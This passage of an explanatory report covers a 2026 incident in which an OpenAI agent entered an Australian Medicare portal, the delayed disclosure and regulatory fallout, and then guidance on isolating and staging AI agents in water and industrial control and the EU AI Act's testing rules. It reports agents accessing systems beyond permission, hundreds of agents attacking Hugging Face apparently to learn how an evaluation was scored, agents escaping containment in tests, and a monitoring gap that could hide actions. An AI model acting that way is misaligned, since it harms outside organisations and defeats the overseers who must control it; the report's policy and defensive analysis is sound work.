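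Reports differ about what else the agent reached. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites the Guardian's report that the agent accessed three other systems. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, officials said the agent had used only public information on three other government websites, which it was allowed to do.

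It is also unclear whether OpenAI was training or evaluating the agent. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes a prototype model in training, while BOL News refers to both training and evaluation. OpenAI found the incident in a review of training and evaluation runs, and in its public statement it said only that its models were trying to look up answers.

Whether this was a training run or an evaluation matters because training changes the model. If it was a training run and the reward depended only on the answer, OpenAI may have rewarded the agent for using data it had no right to see. In an evaluation, the break-in might have raised the agent's score but would not have changed the model.

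In both cases, OpenAI tested its agents on live websites. It had some reason to do so, since people will ask its public models to look things up on the real internet. But saved copies of public web pages would be enough for many questions about health spending, and an agent that broke into a copy would harm nobody.

### Eighty-three days without notice

| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the break-in |
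|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 92 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

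OpenAI has a partial excuse for the first 54 days, because its review covered "billions" of runs. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even with only a billion runs, 100 affected organisations would mean one for every ten million runs. Nobody can find such rare cases by reading transcripts, so software has to catch them during the run, which it evidently failed to do in June.

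The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI knew by then that a government server had a weakness, and somebody with worse intentions could have found it too. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report from the news aggregator HeadTopics, cites home affairs minister Tony Burke's claim that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, a month's delay is dangerous even if the agent itself did no harm.

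OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which probably slowed the response further. Services Australia's staff spent several days checking and repairing the weakness, as staff normally do with such a report. A message headed "our AI agent broke into your server in June" would more likely have reached a minister the same day. But OpenAI did say in the email what the agent had done and offered a briefing, so the agency could also have escalated the matter sooner.

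In a joint release, the prime minister and three other ministers called the disclosure "inadequate". The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in its apology of 29 September that it should have handled its response better, and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks.

### Why the agency didn't notice

Albanese said that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the break-in. The government hasn't published the full report of its review, apparently for national security reasons, so the public still doesn't know whether the portal didn't keep logs that would have shown the intrusion or whether it did and nobody checked them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, official guidance for government and infrastructure operators,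 recommends collecting logs from internet-facing services and analysing them promptly.

In 2024, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had already judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to ten recommendations from the ANAO. Yet after the review of the Medicare incident, the defence minister, Richard Marles, said that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". That is hard to reconcile with the government learning of the break-in from the company whose agent had carried it out. Perhaps the agency watches the systems that hold patients' records more closely than a statistics portal, which would be a sensible use of its staff.

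Services Australia could neither refuse OpenAI's experiment nor set limits for it, and it couldn't stop the agent because it didn't know there was one. By contrast, the owner of the Yokkaichi plant had chosen its trial, and Trane's staff could switch the cooling agent off. OpenAI could argue that a criminal might have used the same weakness, much as Amazon could argue that an ordinary script might have misused its badly configured role. That is a good reason for Services Australia to secure its portal, but it doesn't make the agency a willing participant.

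Calling the incident "minor" also ignores the work the agency did to investigate it. Its analysts worked overnight to find out what had happened, and six government bodies took part in the review. An organisation with fewer staff might have had to take its service offline while it investigated. So a developer that judges the harm only by the data its agent took will underestimate it.

### A duty on the wrong party

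Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires certain operators to report cyber incidents. In CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*, the assistant foreign minister, Matt Thistlethwaite, lists this requirement among the country's existing protections. It is unclear whether it covers a portal for Medicare statistics, but it could hardly have helped here, because Services Australia hadn't noticed the break-in and first heard of it from OpenAI.

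OpenAI knew about the incident since at least August, but AI companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The law would therefore have required only the victim to report it. This makes sense for ordinary hacking, since criminals won't report themselves. But a duty to report might work for AI developers, because they keep records of their agents' actions and have reputations to protect.

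On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents. Another is to explore ways to encourage reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting companies that report them. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents.

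How much such a duty would help depends on when the deadline starts. If the law gave developers three days to report an incident after finding it, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by 15 August at the latest, 26 days earlier than it did. The agency would still have spent 57 days unaware of the break-in. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to search very hard. OpenAI did search, and it received bad publicity that a less careful company would have avoided. The protection for early reports would reduce this problem, though it would work better alongside a duty to monitor agents. Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the government is considering for AI companies. Two of them, security controls at every stage of development and the management of serious risks, come close to a monitoring duty.

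### Whether anybody broke the law

A prosecution over the Medicare case is unlikely. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, and he didn't answer directly.

The review recommends that officials consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the agent to break in. That suits these cases, because OpenAI says the actions were unintended and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary.

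It would be hard to decide which steps are reasonable. In June, OpenAI's agents hadn't yet broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic hadn't yet found any of its own incidents, so OpenAI could say that it had little warning. A prosecutor could reply that a company doesn't need a precedent to see the risk of giving an agent open internet access without its usual safeguards. After the summer of 2026, no developer could plausibly say that it had little warning.

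Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that fines don't work on such wealthy companies and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. He may be right about fines, but personal liability would give those people a strong motive to keep quiet about incidents that are recorded only in the company's own logs. Without protection for prompt reports, affected agencies could learn less about them under harsher penalties.

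### Hugging Face and US government sites

The Medicare break-in was the earliest of the publicly described OpenAI cases but not the first to become known. In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had probed US government sites over the summer. In each case, OpenAI's containment failed, and the outside organizations had no part in designing the test.

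The Australian Signals Directorate now counts "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" among new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. For an infrastructure operator, this means an AI agent could break in without any hostile aim and may only be looking for information. Such an agent could choose targets for the information they hold, so a small utility with useful records might attract one even if criminals would ignore it.

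### Two pauses in training

In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training models intended for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

The second pause followed a September incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause applied to OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, this time without internet access, and OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October. Between those dates, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and described new measures against rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI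 outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

Cutting off internet access is probably the most valuable of these changes for outsiders, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It needs testing like any other barrier, so OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape. Some of them reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found, and it also told the makers of the affected software, so the tests helped other organisations too. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, whose developers had corrected the underlying error in February but hadn't yet released a new version.

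According to The Tribune, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There could still be a difficult way to do so unnoticed, or an easy way that the monitors would detect. Detecting an escape helps only if someone stops the agent in time, which requires a faster response than the 54 days in the Medicare case.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. In October they reported several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its "production safeguards", but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI's claim covered only those safeguards, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one, so outsiders also need to know whether the safeguards on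 research and training are equally sound.

### A safety case for a training run

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that frontier training runs should require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's proposal would apply them earlier, to training.

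That is the right stage for the Medicare case, because an argument that a finished model is safe for customers would have come too late for Services Australia. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU law, covers models that it has released. It covers models used internally only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

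A safety case for the June run might have claimed that the agent would not break into anything, that monitors would catch it if it did, and that OpenAI would promptly tell anyone affected. All three would have turned out false. Writing them down beforehand might still have helped, because a reviewer could have asked which monitor would notice a break-in while the agent was working on a question about health spending, or whom OpenAI would call at a foreign government.

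The first claim is especially hard to support during training, because training changes the model. Suppose OpenAI wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent breaks into an outside system less than once in ten million runs. By the 3/t formula, it needs 30 million runs without a break-in, which a company with billions of runs could collect. But the count restarts whenever the model changes, as it does when a utility retrains its pump agent. The safety case would therefore have to depend mainly on barriers that stay the same during training, such as the lack of an internet connection.

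Someone outside OpenAI also has to be able to reject a safety case. If OpenAI writes and approves its own, an organisation like Services Australia gains little from them, since its interests count only as far as OpenAI considers them. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models independently, and the institute could also examine the safety case for a training run. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, supports independent testing but asks where the government will find people with the skills to do it. An Australian regulator would also have to examine training runs that take place on another continent, months before anyone in Australia can use the model.

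## Government guidance on separating and staging AI in industrial control

Services Australia had no say in OpenAI's experiment, but a water utility that buys an agent can decide how to test it and how to connect it to the pumps. In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published advice on both, for systems ranging from software that predicts faults to agents that control equipment.

They suggest first asking whether an established tool would do the job. This is a fair question for pump scheduling, because Patel and colleagues' agent hardly cut costs in simulation, though it kept the tanks within their limits more often.

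### From a rough simulator to the live network

If the utility still wants an agent, it should start by testing the agent on equipment built for that purpose. The first tests can be crude, since crude tests run faster and let engineers try more versions. As the agent matures, they should move to more realistic systems that still don't deliver the service, including hardware in the loop. CISA and its partners add that virtual controllers can speed up testing when engineers don't need to model physical effects. Engineers could use them to check whether a pump station accepts the agent's commands, but not whether a valve closes so fast that the pressure surge bursts a pipe.

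The agencies say the utility should move the agent into production only after "sufficient testing" on such systems, and that the purpose of the move is "additional testing". They therefore treat early live operation as part of the test. This is realistic, since no simulator or test bench has the town's actual pipes and customers. The field test at Yokkaichi worked the same way.

A test needs a planned length and a result that would end it, but the agencies specify neither. They also don't say how much earlier testing is enough. Their closest guidance advises operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. Their list of people who should help govern the AI includes senior leaders, technical experts, security staff and vendors, but not the customers whose water supply is part of the test.

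A utility could fill these gaps with a written plan for the live stage. For example, the agent might run one station for 90 days, and a named manager would end the trial if any tank fell below a set level. By the 3/t formula, 90 days without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures probably happen less than once a month, so the plan should also include protections for customers after day 90.

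The agencies describe a maintenance system that can only read data from the plant, and they suggest passing an AI's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. These arrangements are close to shadow mode and advisory mode, which the document's testing advice doesn't mention. A utility could set its own stages, starting with read-only access, then recommendations, then control.

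The agencies also want operators to avoid exposing live data in test systems. But a digital twin needs that data, and a good one contains much of what an attacker would want to know about the network. The utility would therefore have to protect the twin almost as carefully as the waterworks, even though the twin cannot control the pumps.

### Data that only flows outward

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out and the AI has no lasting access to that network. At the water utility, a computer inside the OT network could copy tank levels and pump states to a server in the buffer network every fifteen minutes, and the agent would read them there. If the agent mistook the real pump 3 for the simulated one, or if an intruder took over the agent, it would have no connection for sending a command.

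This would also have prevented the kind of mistake that Anthropic and Irregular made about their test machines. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with other US government departments, mentions data diodes, which are hardware devices that let data pass in only one direction. Unlike a firewall, which an engineer can misconfigure, a diode can't be reversed by any software setting.

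However, an agent can't run a pump if it can't send commands into the OT network. One-way flow out of that network suits shadow mode, and it suits advisory mode if an operator reads the agent's advice on a separate screen and types in the settings. Closed-loop control needs a path inward, so the utility has to replace its strongest form of separation with weaker ones just when the agent starts to act.

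The utility could put the agent on a computer inside the OT network. The agencies tell operators to ask vendors whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the internet. This shuts out the internet but puts the agent on the same network as the pumps. The utility could instead keep the agent outside and open a connection that carries only six numbers, one set point for each station. The first arrangement seems reasonable for a small, fixed model like the one Patel and colleagues trained. The second is better for a language model, which might try almost anything it had access to, because it limits the model to sending those six numbers.

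### Protections for an agent that can act

The other measures in the December guidance matter most once commands can reach the equipment.

| Measure | Failure it would stop at the water utility | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved connection paths | A vendor's permanent remote link gives an outsider a way to the pumps | Somebody misuses the approved path |
| A person in the loop for active control | The agent shuts a station because of a faulty reading | The operator approves the shutdown |
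| A separate logged identity for the AI | The log blames an engineer for the agent's command | The log records the command but doesn't prevent it |
| Operating limits | The agent drains a tank below its minimum | Many permitted commands wear out a pump |
| Fallback to conventional or manual control | The pumps have no instructions when the agent fails | Nobody on shift remembers how to run them by hand |

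Giving the agent its own account also lets an operator disable it while others keep working. If the agent acts through an engineer's account, the utility can't block it without locking out the engineer too, perhaps during an emergency that the agent caused.

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, but they don't forbid it. They worry that problems may escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does change the controls, they suggest designing the system so that a safety threshold, a change of state or a reading from another sensor triggers human intervention. A second sensor would help when a tank's level sensor sticks at "full", a failure that operating limits can miss. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank would give a conflicting reading, which could pause the agent and call an operator.

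The agencies are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. In the last phase of Fasha and colleagues' plan for Jordan, a language model could isolate whole zones by itself. A utility probably could not allow that and still follow this advice, unless it didn't count cutting off a zone's water as a safety decision.

As a fallback, operators should add written steps for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing incident procedures. The agencies also warn about staff losing practice at manual control, so a utility could have each shift run one station by hand for a few hours every month. The agent would save slightly less energy, but the utility would find out whether its fallback works.

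### What two later documents add

The April 2026 document is about zero trust, an approach to security in which no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network. The system checks each request, and its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. Several of the document's recommendations apply to the pump agent, although it isn't about AI and its main audience is the US government.

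Remote users should enter the OT network only through a jump host, a secured computer that checks who they are and can record what they do. Access should last only as long as the job. If the vendor needs to adjust the agent, the utility could give the vendor a scheduled two-hour window instead of a permanent login. But CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable", because strict checks must not keep operators away from the equipment when safety is at stake. The document also recommends that each part of the OT network be able to work without outside connections, so a pump station should keep running if the link to the agent breaks.

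Changes to OT should go through a formal review that covers engineering, safety, physical limits such as power and weight, day-to-day operations and maintenance. Staff should make a full backup immediately before and after each change. If a water utility counted a new version of its agent as a change, the safety reviewers would have to consider how it might affect the water supply, whereas CIP-010 only requires a check on security controls. These reviews are slow, and a utility that retrained its agent every month would need twelve a year. It might therefore keep each version longer, which would also give each one a longer test record.

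The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from four other countries, including CISA. The document mainly covers agents built on language models in ordinary office and business computing, and it refers readers to the December guidance for governing AI in OT. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to critical systems. A utility that took this literally might let such an agent draft maintenance reports but not run the pumps.

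The document adds a step-by-step rollout, which the December guidance lacks. Organisations should start an agent with little access and independence, increase both in steps, and take them away if it fails. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice in July. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys and be unable to alter the logs. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need a person's approval, because an agent making this decision could classify a dangerous action as routine.

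The agencies also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This suggestion is weaker than the others because similar agents may fail together, as the program versions did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

The agencies warn that language-model agents may change their behaviour when someone is evaluating them, and that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They recommend planning for unexpected behaviour and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency. This is good advice for a business network, where staff can restore a file, but a waterworks can reverse fewer of its actions, so it should be slower to extend an agent's access.

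### How an X-ray laboratory separates agents from its instruments

None of these documents contains a detailed engineering design. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Advanced Photon Source, a US government facility where visiting scientists study samples with powerful X-rays. Agents there can move motors, focus the beam and take scans.

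The agent sends a request, such as "take an image at this position", to a front end. The front end passes the request to a separate program, the worker, which drives the instrument. The agent never calls the instrument's control software directly. The front end can handle several conversations at once, but the worker finishes each command before starting the next.

Du and colleagues separate the two mainly for reliability, since some control software can crash when it receives several calls at once. The split does little for safety by itself, because a front end that accepts a harmful request will pass it on like any other. Most of the protection comes from layers that the agent can't change:

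- **Fixed limits.** The instrument's own software or hardware limits how far and how fast motors move, and rejects forbidden combinations of settings.
- **A gateway.** It sits between the agent's computer and the control system and lets the agent read a chosen set of values. It allows changes only to those that the current job needs, whatever the agent's code tries to do.
- **A lock.** Only one user or program at a time can command an instrument, and a human operator can take control back.

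One deployed version uses an existing program, the Queue Server, as the worker. While a scan is running, the agent can still read a motor's position, but the Queue Server rejects any command to move the motor. The Queue Server can't detect someone moving the motor by hand or through another program, so this protection works only if everyone sends commands through it.

People should confirm consequential or irreversible actions before they happen, but the front end in that deployed version has no approval step, and a command to set a device takes effect at once. Du and colleagues left the step out deliberately because they want it in the software that runs the agent, where the operator is working. They warn that without it the agent will operate hardware without review. The choice is defensible, because approval rules in many separate front ends could contradict one another. But it depends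 on two teams understanding their agreement the same way, and Anthropic and Irregular show how that can go wrong. A utility could lower the risk by having the front end refuse to start until it detects an approval step.

The laboratory's tools and written procedures should be released as reviewed, numbered versions so that staff can return to an earlier one. An agent may suggest improvements to a procedure after an experiment, but the changes take effect only after experts evaluate and approve them. This would prevent the constant change that made it hard to tell what the cooling trials had tested. If the usual AI model is unavailable, the software should tell the user or ask for approval before switching to another.

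The design also says that when a request gets no reply, the software should check whether the instrument accepted it before sending it again. Otherwise, a pump agent that requested a 10% speed increase twice because the first reply was lost would raise the speed by 21%.

These facilities are laboratories, not utilities, and Du and colleagues base their recommendations on experience rather than a controlled trial. The biggest difference from a utility is that an X-ray instrument can usually stop and wait, so rejecting any doubtful command is a safe default. A waterworks has to keep supplying the town. If its gateway rejected every command from a confused agent, the pumps would keep doing whatever they were doing, and a tank could still run dry. A utility that copied the design would have to make the station fall back to its conventional schedule after each rejected command.

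### Ninety-six approvals a day

All of this relies on people to approve important commands, and they may be poor at it. The pump agent can change its settings 96 times a day. An operator who spends two minutes checking each change will spend more than three hours a day on checks, and she will be tempted to stop looking closely.

Suppose one recommendation in 200 is dangerous, or about one every two days. An operator who catches 90% of them lets one through every three weeks. If her attention slips and she catches only half, one gets through about every four days. In both cases the log records that a person approved every command.

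False alarms wear her attention down further. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare an AI's false alarms with how often the real problem occurs. Suppose a main bursts on one day in 100. The agent detects 95% of bursts but also raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days. The share of alarms that are real is then

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. An operator who has just checked five false alarms may not hurry to the sixth.

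Human approval can also be too slow. If a burst main leaks 100 litres a second, a ten-minute wait for an operator wastes 60,000 litres. That loss is acceptable if the wait avoids cutting off a hospital by mistake. But an overloaded power line may need a response in less than ten minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

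The best reply is to ask for fewer approvals. The agencies suggest sorting actions by likely impact and reversibility. The utility could let the agent make small changes in pump speed within fixed limits but require approval to isolate a zone. If it also capped the agent at twelve changes a day, as Patel and colleagues did to reduce wear, an operator could check all twelve in 24 minutes. Or she could approve the next day's schedule each afternoon, when she has time to run it through a simulator. Ordinary protective equipment, which doesn't need an agent, should handle emergencies that are too fast for a person.

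The utility should also test the operators who review the recommendations. The agencies give no figures for how often people catch a bad command, so the utility would have to measure this itself. It could occasionally insert a dangerous recommendation among the real ones and have software discard it if an operator approves it. If the operators caught all 20 inserted in a year, the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate would be about 14%. This test would be inexpensive and would be a better measure of the safeguard than a log with thousands of approvals. It might also keep the operators alert, since they would know that some recommendations were deliberately wrong.

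### AI tools that nobody approved

The guidance covers only AI that an organisation knows it has. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. At 26 of them, interviewees reported that staff were using AI tools without approval. One interviewee put the share of staff doing so at "close to 80 or 90%". The users included administrators with special access to computer systems.

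This was mostly people typing questions into public chatbots. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no evidence of unapproved agents, no use in safety-critical work and no major incidents. That is reassuring, but most interviewees were in senior or management roles and could report only what they knew about. An engineer who had let an unapproved agent work on the pump schedule would have had good reason not to mention it.

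The utility's separation would still help. If data only flows outward, an assistant on an engineer's laptop in the office can't reach the pumps, whether or not anyone approved it. But the engineer might ask a chatbot for next week's schedule, carry it into the control room and type it in herself. The utility could catch a bad schedule then if it reviewed every change the same way, whoever or whatever wrote it. A reviewer can notice that a schedule would empty a tank without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

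But one-way flow can't stop information from leaving. If the engineer pastes a diagram of the network into a public chatbot, she sends out the kind of data that CISA and its partners most want operators to protect. The one organisation that reported no unapproved use said it had blocked such tools early and thoroughly. But blocking doesn't cover personal phones or home computers, and interviewees at other organisations said unapproved use had continued after approved tools were introduced. An approved assistant is still worth offering, because some staff would use it and the utility could see what they asked.

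### Advice with "if possible" in it

CISA and its partners state that all actions under the December guidance are voluntary. In one place they say that operators should move AI into production only after enough testing elsewhere, but in another they merely ask operators to "consider" using test equipment first, "if possible". A utility in a hurry could follow the second passage and still claim to have followed the guidance.

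The qualification is reasonable because a small waterworks may have no test bench and no money for one. In its zero trust document, CISA likewise accepts that operators can't always afford to test security patches away from the live system, and it tells them to ask the vendor how it tested. For an AI agent, the vendor's answer is a weaker substitute because the vendor didn't test on the utility's own system. A strict rule might also require the wrong tests because, as the agencies point out, existing AI standards mostly suit ordinary computing rather than OT.

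Voluntary guidance can still have some force. A utility can write parts of it into a contract, and the agencies suggest terms that would let the operator switch off AI features and require the vendor to report signs that its AI gives bad advice. These terms protect customers only if the utility asks for them. A court might also compare the utility's testing with the agencies' recommendations, but only after an agent had caused damage.

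The larger problem with "if possible" is that the utility decides what is possible and doesn't have to tell anyone. A binding rule could require a utility that skips a stage to record why and what it did instead, without requiring every small waterworks to have a test bench. CIP-010-5 similarly requires utilities to document how a test environment differs from the live one.

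## The EU AI Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions

A utility in the European Union that tests an agent on its live network may be legally required to comply with the AI Act. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk and has separate provisions for trials outside the laboratory. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended several of these provisions. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the changes marked.

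### Where the exemption for testing ends

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts an AI system on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", done to gather reliable data and to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

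Work on the pump agent in a simulator or digital twin is therefore exempt. A hardware-in-the-loop test probably is too, because the water is simulated even though the controller is real. The exemption ends once the agent runs real pumps.

The testing rules also benefit developers, because a trial that meets all the conditions doesn't count as putting the system on the market or into service. A vendor can therefore try an agent on real pumps before the agent meets every requirement for a finished product. The Act's stated reason for this, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is to speed up the development of high-risk systems. If a trial breaks the conditions, it loses this protection, and the agent may count as deployed under the Act.

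### Whether the pump agent is high-risk

The main testing rules, in Article 60, apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Its point 2 covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent at a waterworks is therefore high-risk only if it is a safety component.

Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The Omnibus adds that a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

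Under the AI Act, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, and a vendor could describe the pump agent as a tool for saving electricity. The exception would still make the agent a safety component if it could empty a tank and leave a hospital without water.

Operating limits make this harder to judge. If the station's own controller blocks every command that would empty a tank, a failure of the agent might endanger nobody. The Act doesn't specify whether to assess the agent alone or together with such protections. If they are assessed together, the protections could take the agent outside the testing rules. The treatment of property damage is also unclear, because the definition mentions property but the exception doesn't. An optimiser that could flood cellars but not hurt anyone might therefore fall outside the rules.

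A provider can also argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. This argument would be hard to make for an agent that chooses when pumps run, so the rest of this section assumes that the pump agent is high-risk.

### The steps in Article 60

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or uses it under its own name. The utility that uses a vendor's agent is the deployer. For a trial on the live network, the provider must:

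1. Write a testing plan that covers the aims, methods, place, population, duration and monitoring, and submit it to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.
2. Obtain the authority's approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, this counts as approval, unless national law rules that out.
3. Register the trial. Infrastructure trials follow a separate procedure from most others.
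4. Give the utility the relevant information and sign an agreement with it on who is responsible for what.
5. Obtain informed consent from the test's "subjects", who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it.
6. Oversee the trial, together with the utility, through qualified people who have the authority to do the job.
7. Ensure that the agent's decisions can be "effectively reversed and disregarded".
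8. Finish within six months. It can add up to six more by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why.

A provider based outside the EU needs a legal representative in the EU. The authority can inspect the trial without warning, and the provider must send it the final outcomes. Article 60 doesn't require the provider to publish those outcomes.

### Three months on one pump station

Suppose that on 1 March a vendor submits a plan to run one of the utility's six stations, which supplies a district of 20,000 people. If national law allows silent approval and the authority hasn't replied by 31 March, the trial can run from April to the end of June.

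Article 60 allows trials of up to a year. A trial that long would include a winter, but even if it had no dangerous failures, the true rate could still plausibly be about three a year. From December 2027, Article 9 will require providers to test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance, but it doesn't specify any numbers.

The vendor must also run the trial before it puts the agent on the market. If the agent is already on sale, the utility's first three months with it legally count as ordinary use, even if the engineers call them a test. This rule suits a product that works the same way everywhere, but a pump agent needs a new trial in each town. If the vendor trains a new agent for each town, each one might count as a new system, but the Act doesn't settle this.

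### Whose consent the vendor needs

The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test. Operators who work with the agent probably qualify, but it is unclear whether the district's 20,000 residents do. The answer could determine whether the trial can happen.

If the residents are subjects, the vendor must tell each of them about the trial and their right to refuse. It must also date and document each consent and provide a copy, as Mishcon de Reya notes. Even if each resident had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 20,000 would agree is about two in a billion (0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). One refusal would block the trial, because the utility can't send one household water pumped on the old schedule, and cutting off the household would penalise it for refusing.

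The narrower reading, in which the residents aren't subjects, seems more likely. The Act uses "affected persons" elsewhere, so its drafters had another term for people who only experience the effects. They also wrote a registration procedure specifically for infrastructure trials, which would have little use if every customer had to agree. But the only exception to consent is for law enforcement, and a court could conclude that the drafters would have written one for utilities if they had wanted one.

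Lawmakers may not have considered water supplies when they wrote these rules. The consent form must include the trial's EU-wide identification number, but the rule that assigns this number to other trials doesn't clearly cover infrastructure trials.

The narrower reading allows the trial but gives no say to the people who might lose their water. The consent rule would mainly protect the operators, who may find it hard to refuse their employer. The utility could still tell every household about the trial beforehand, give them a number to call, and arrange a backup supply for anyone who needs water for medical treatment at home. These measures would help residents more than a consent rule that doesn't cover them, though they wouldn't amount to consent.

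### Reversing a decision after a pipe has burst

Article 60 requires that an AI system's "predictions, recommendations or decisions" can be "effectively" reversed, but it doesn't mention their effects. If an agent being tested in a water network raises the pressure and an old main bursts, an operator can change the setting back but can't undo the damage. Read literally, Article 60 allows the test as long as somebody can change the setting back. That reading would permit almost any command, including one that floods a street, and the word "effectively" would add very little.

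If the effects must be reversible too, closed-loop trials become nearly impossible, since any change in pressure can break a weak pipe. A different article, on what the European Commission must consider before adding new high-risk uses, supports this stricter reading because it rules out treating harm to health or safety as easily reversible. However, it refers to "outcomes" rather than decisions.

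The Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of certain products, such as machinery, under the authorities for each sector. These tests must meet most of the conditions in Article 60, but not the reversibility condition. Perhaps legislators left it out because a machine's movements can't be undone. If so, it is hard to see why they kept it for water and electricity, where it is just as difficult to meet.

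A sensible compromise would be to ask whether operators have time to undo a decision before it does harm. Suppose a tank holds 1,500 cubic metres above its minimum and the district uses 125 an hour. If the agent wrongly stops a pump, the operators have twelve hours to restart it. But if it closes a valve too fast, the pressure surge may burst a pipe within seconds. The vendor could therefore let the agent decide when pumps run but have the station's controller limit how quickly the pressure changes. The Act does not prescribe this test, but an authority could refuse to approve a plan without such limits.

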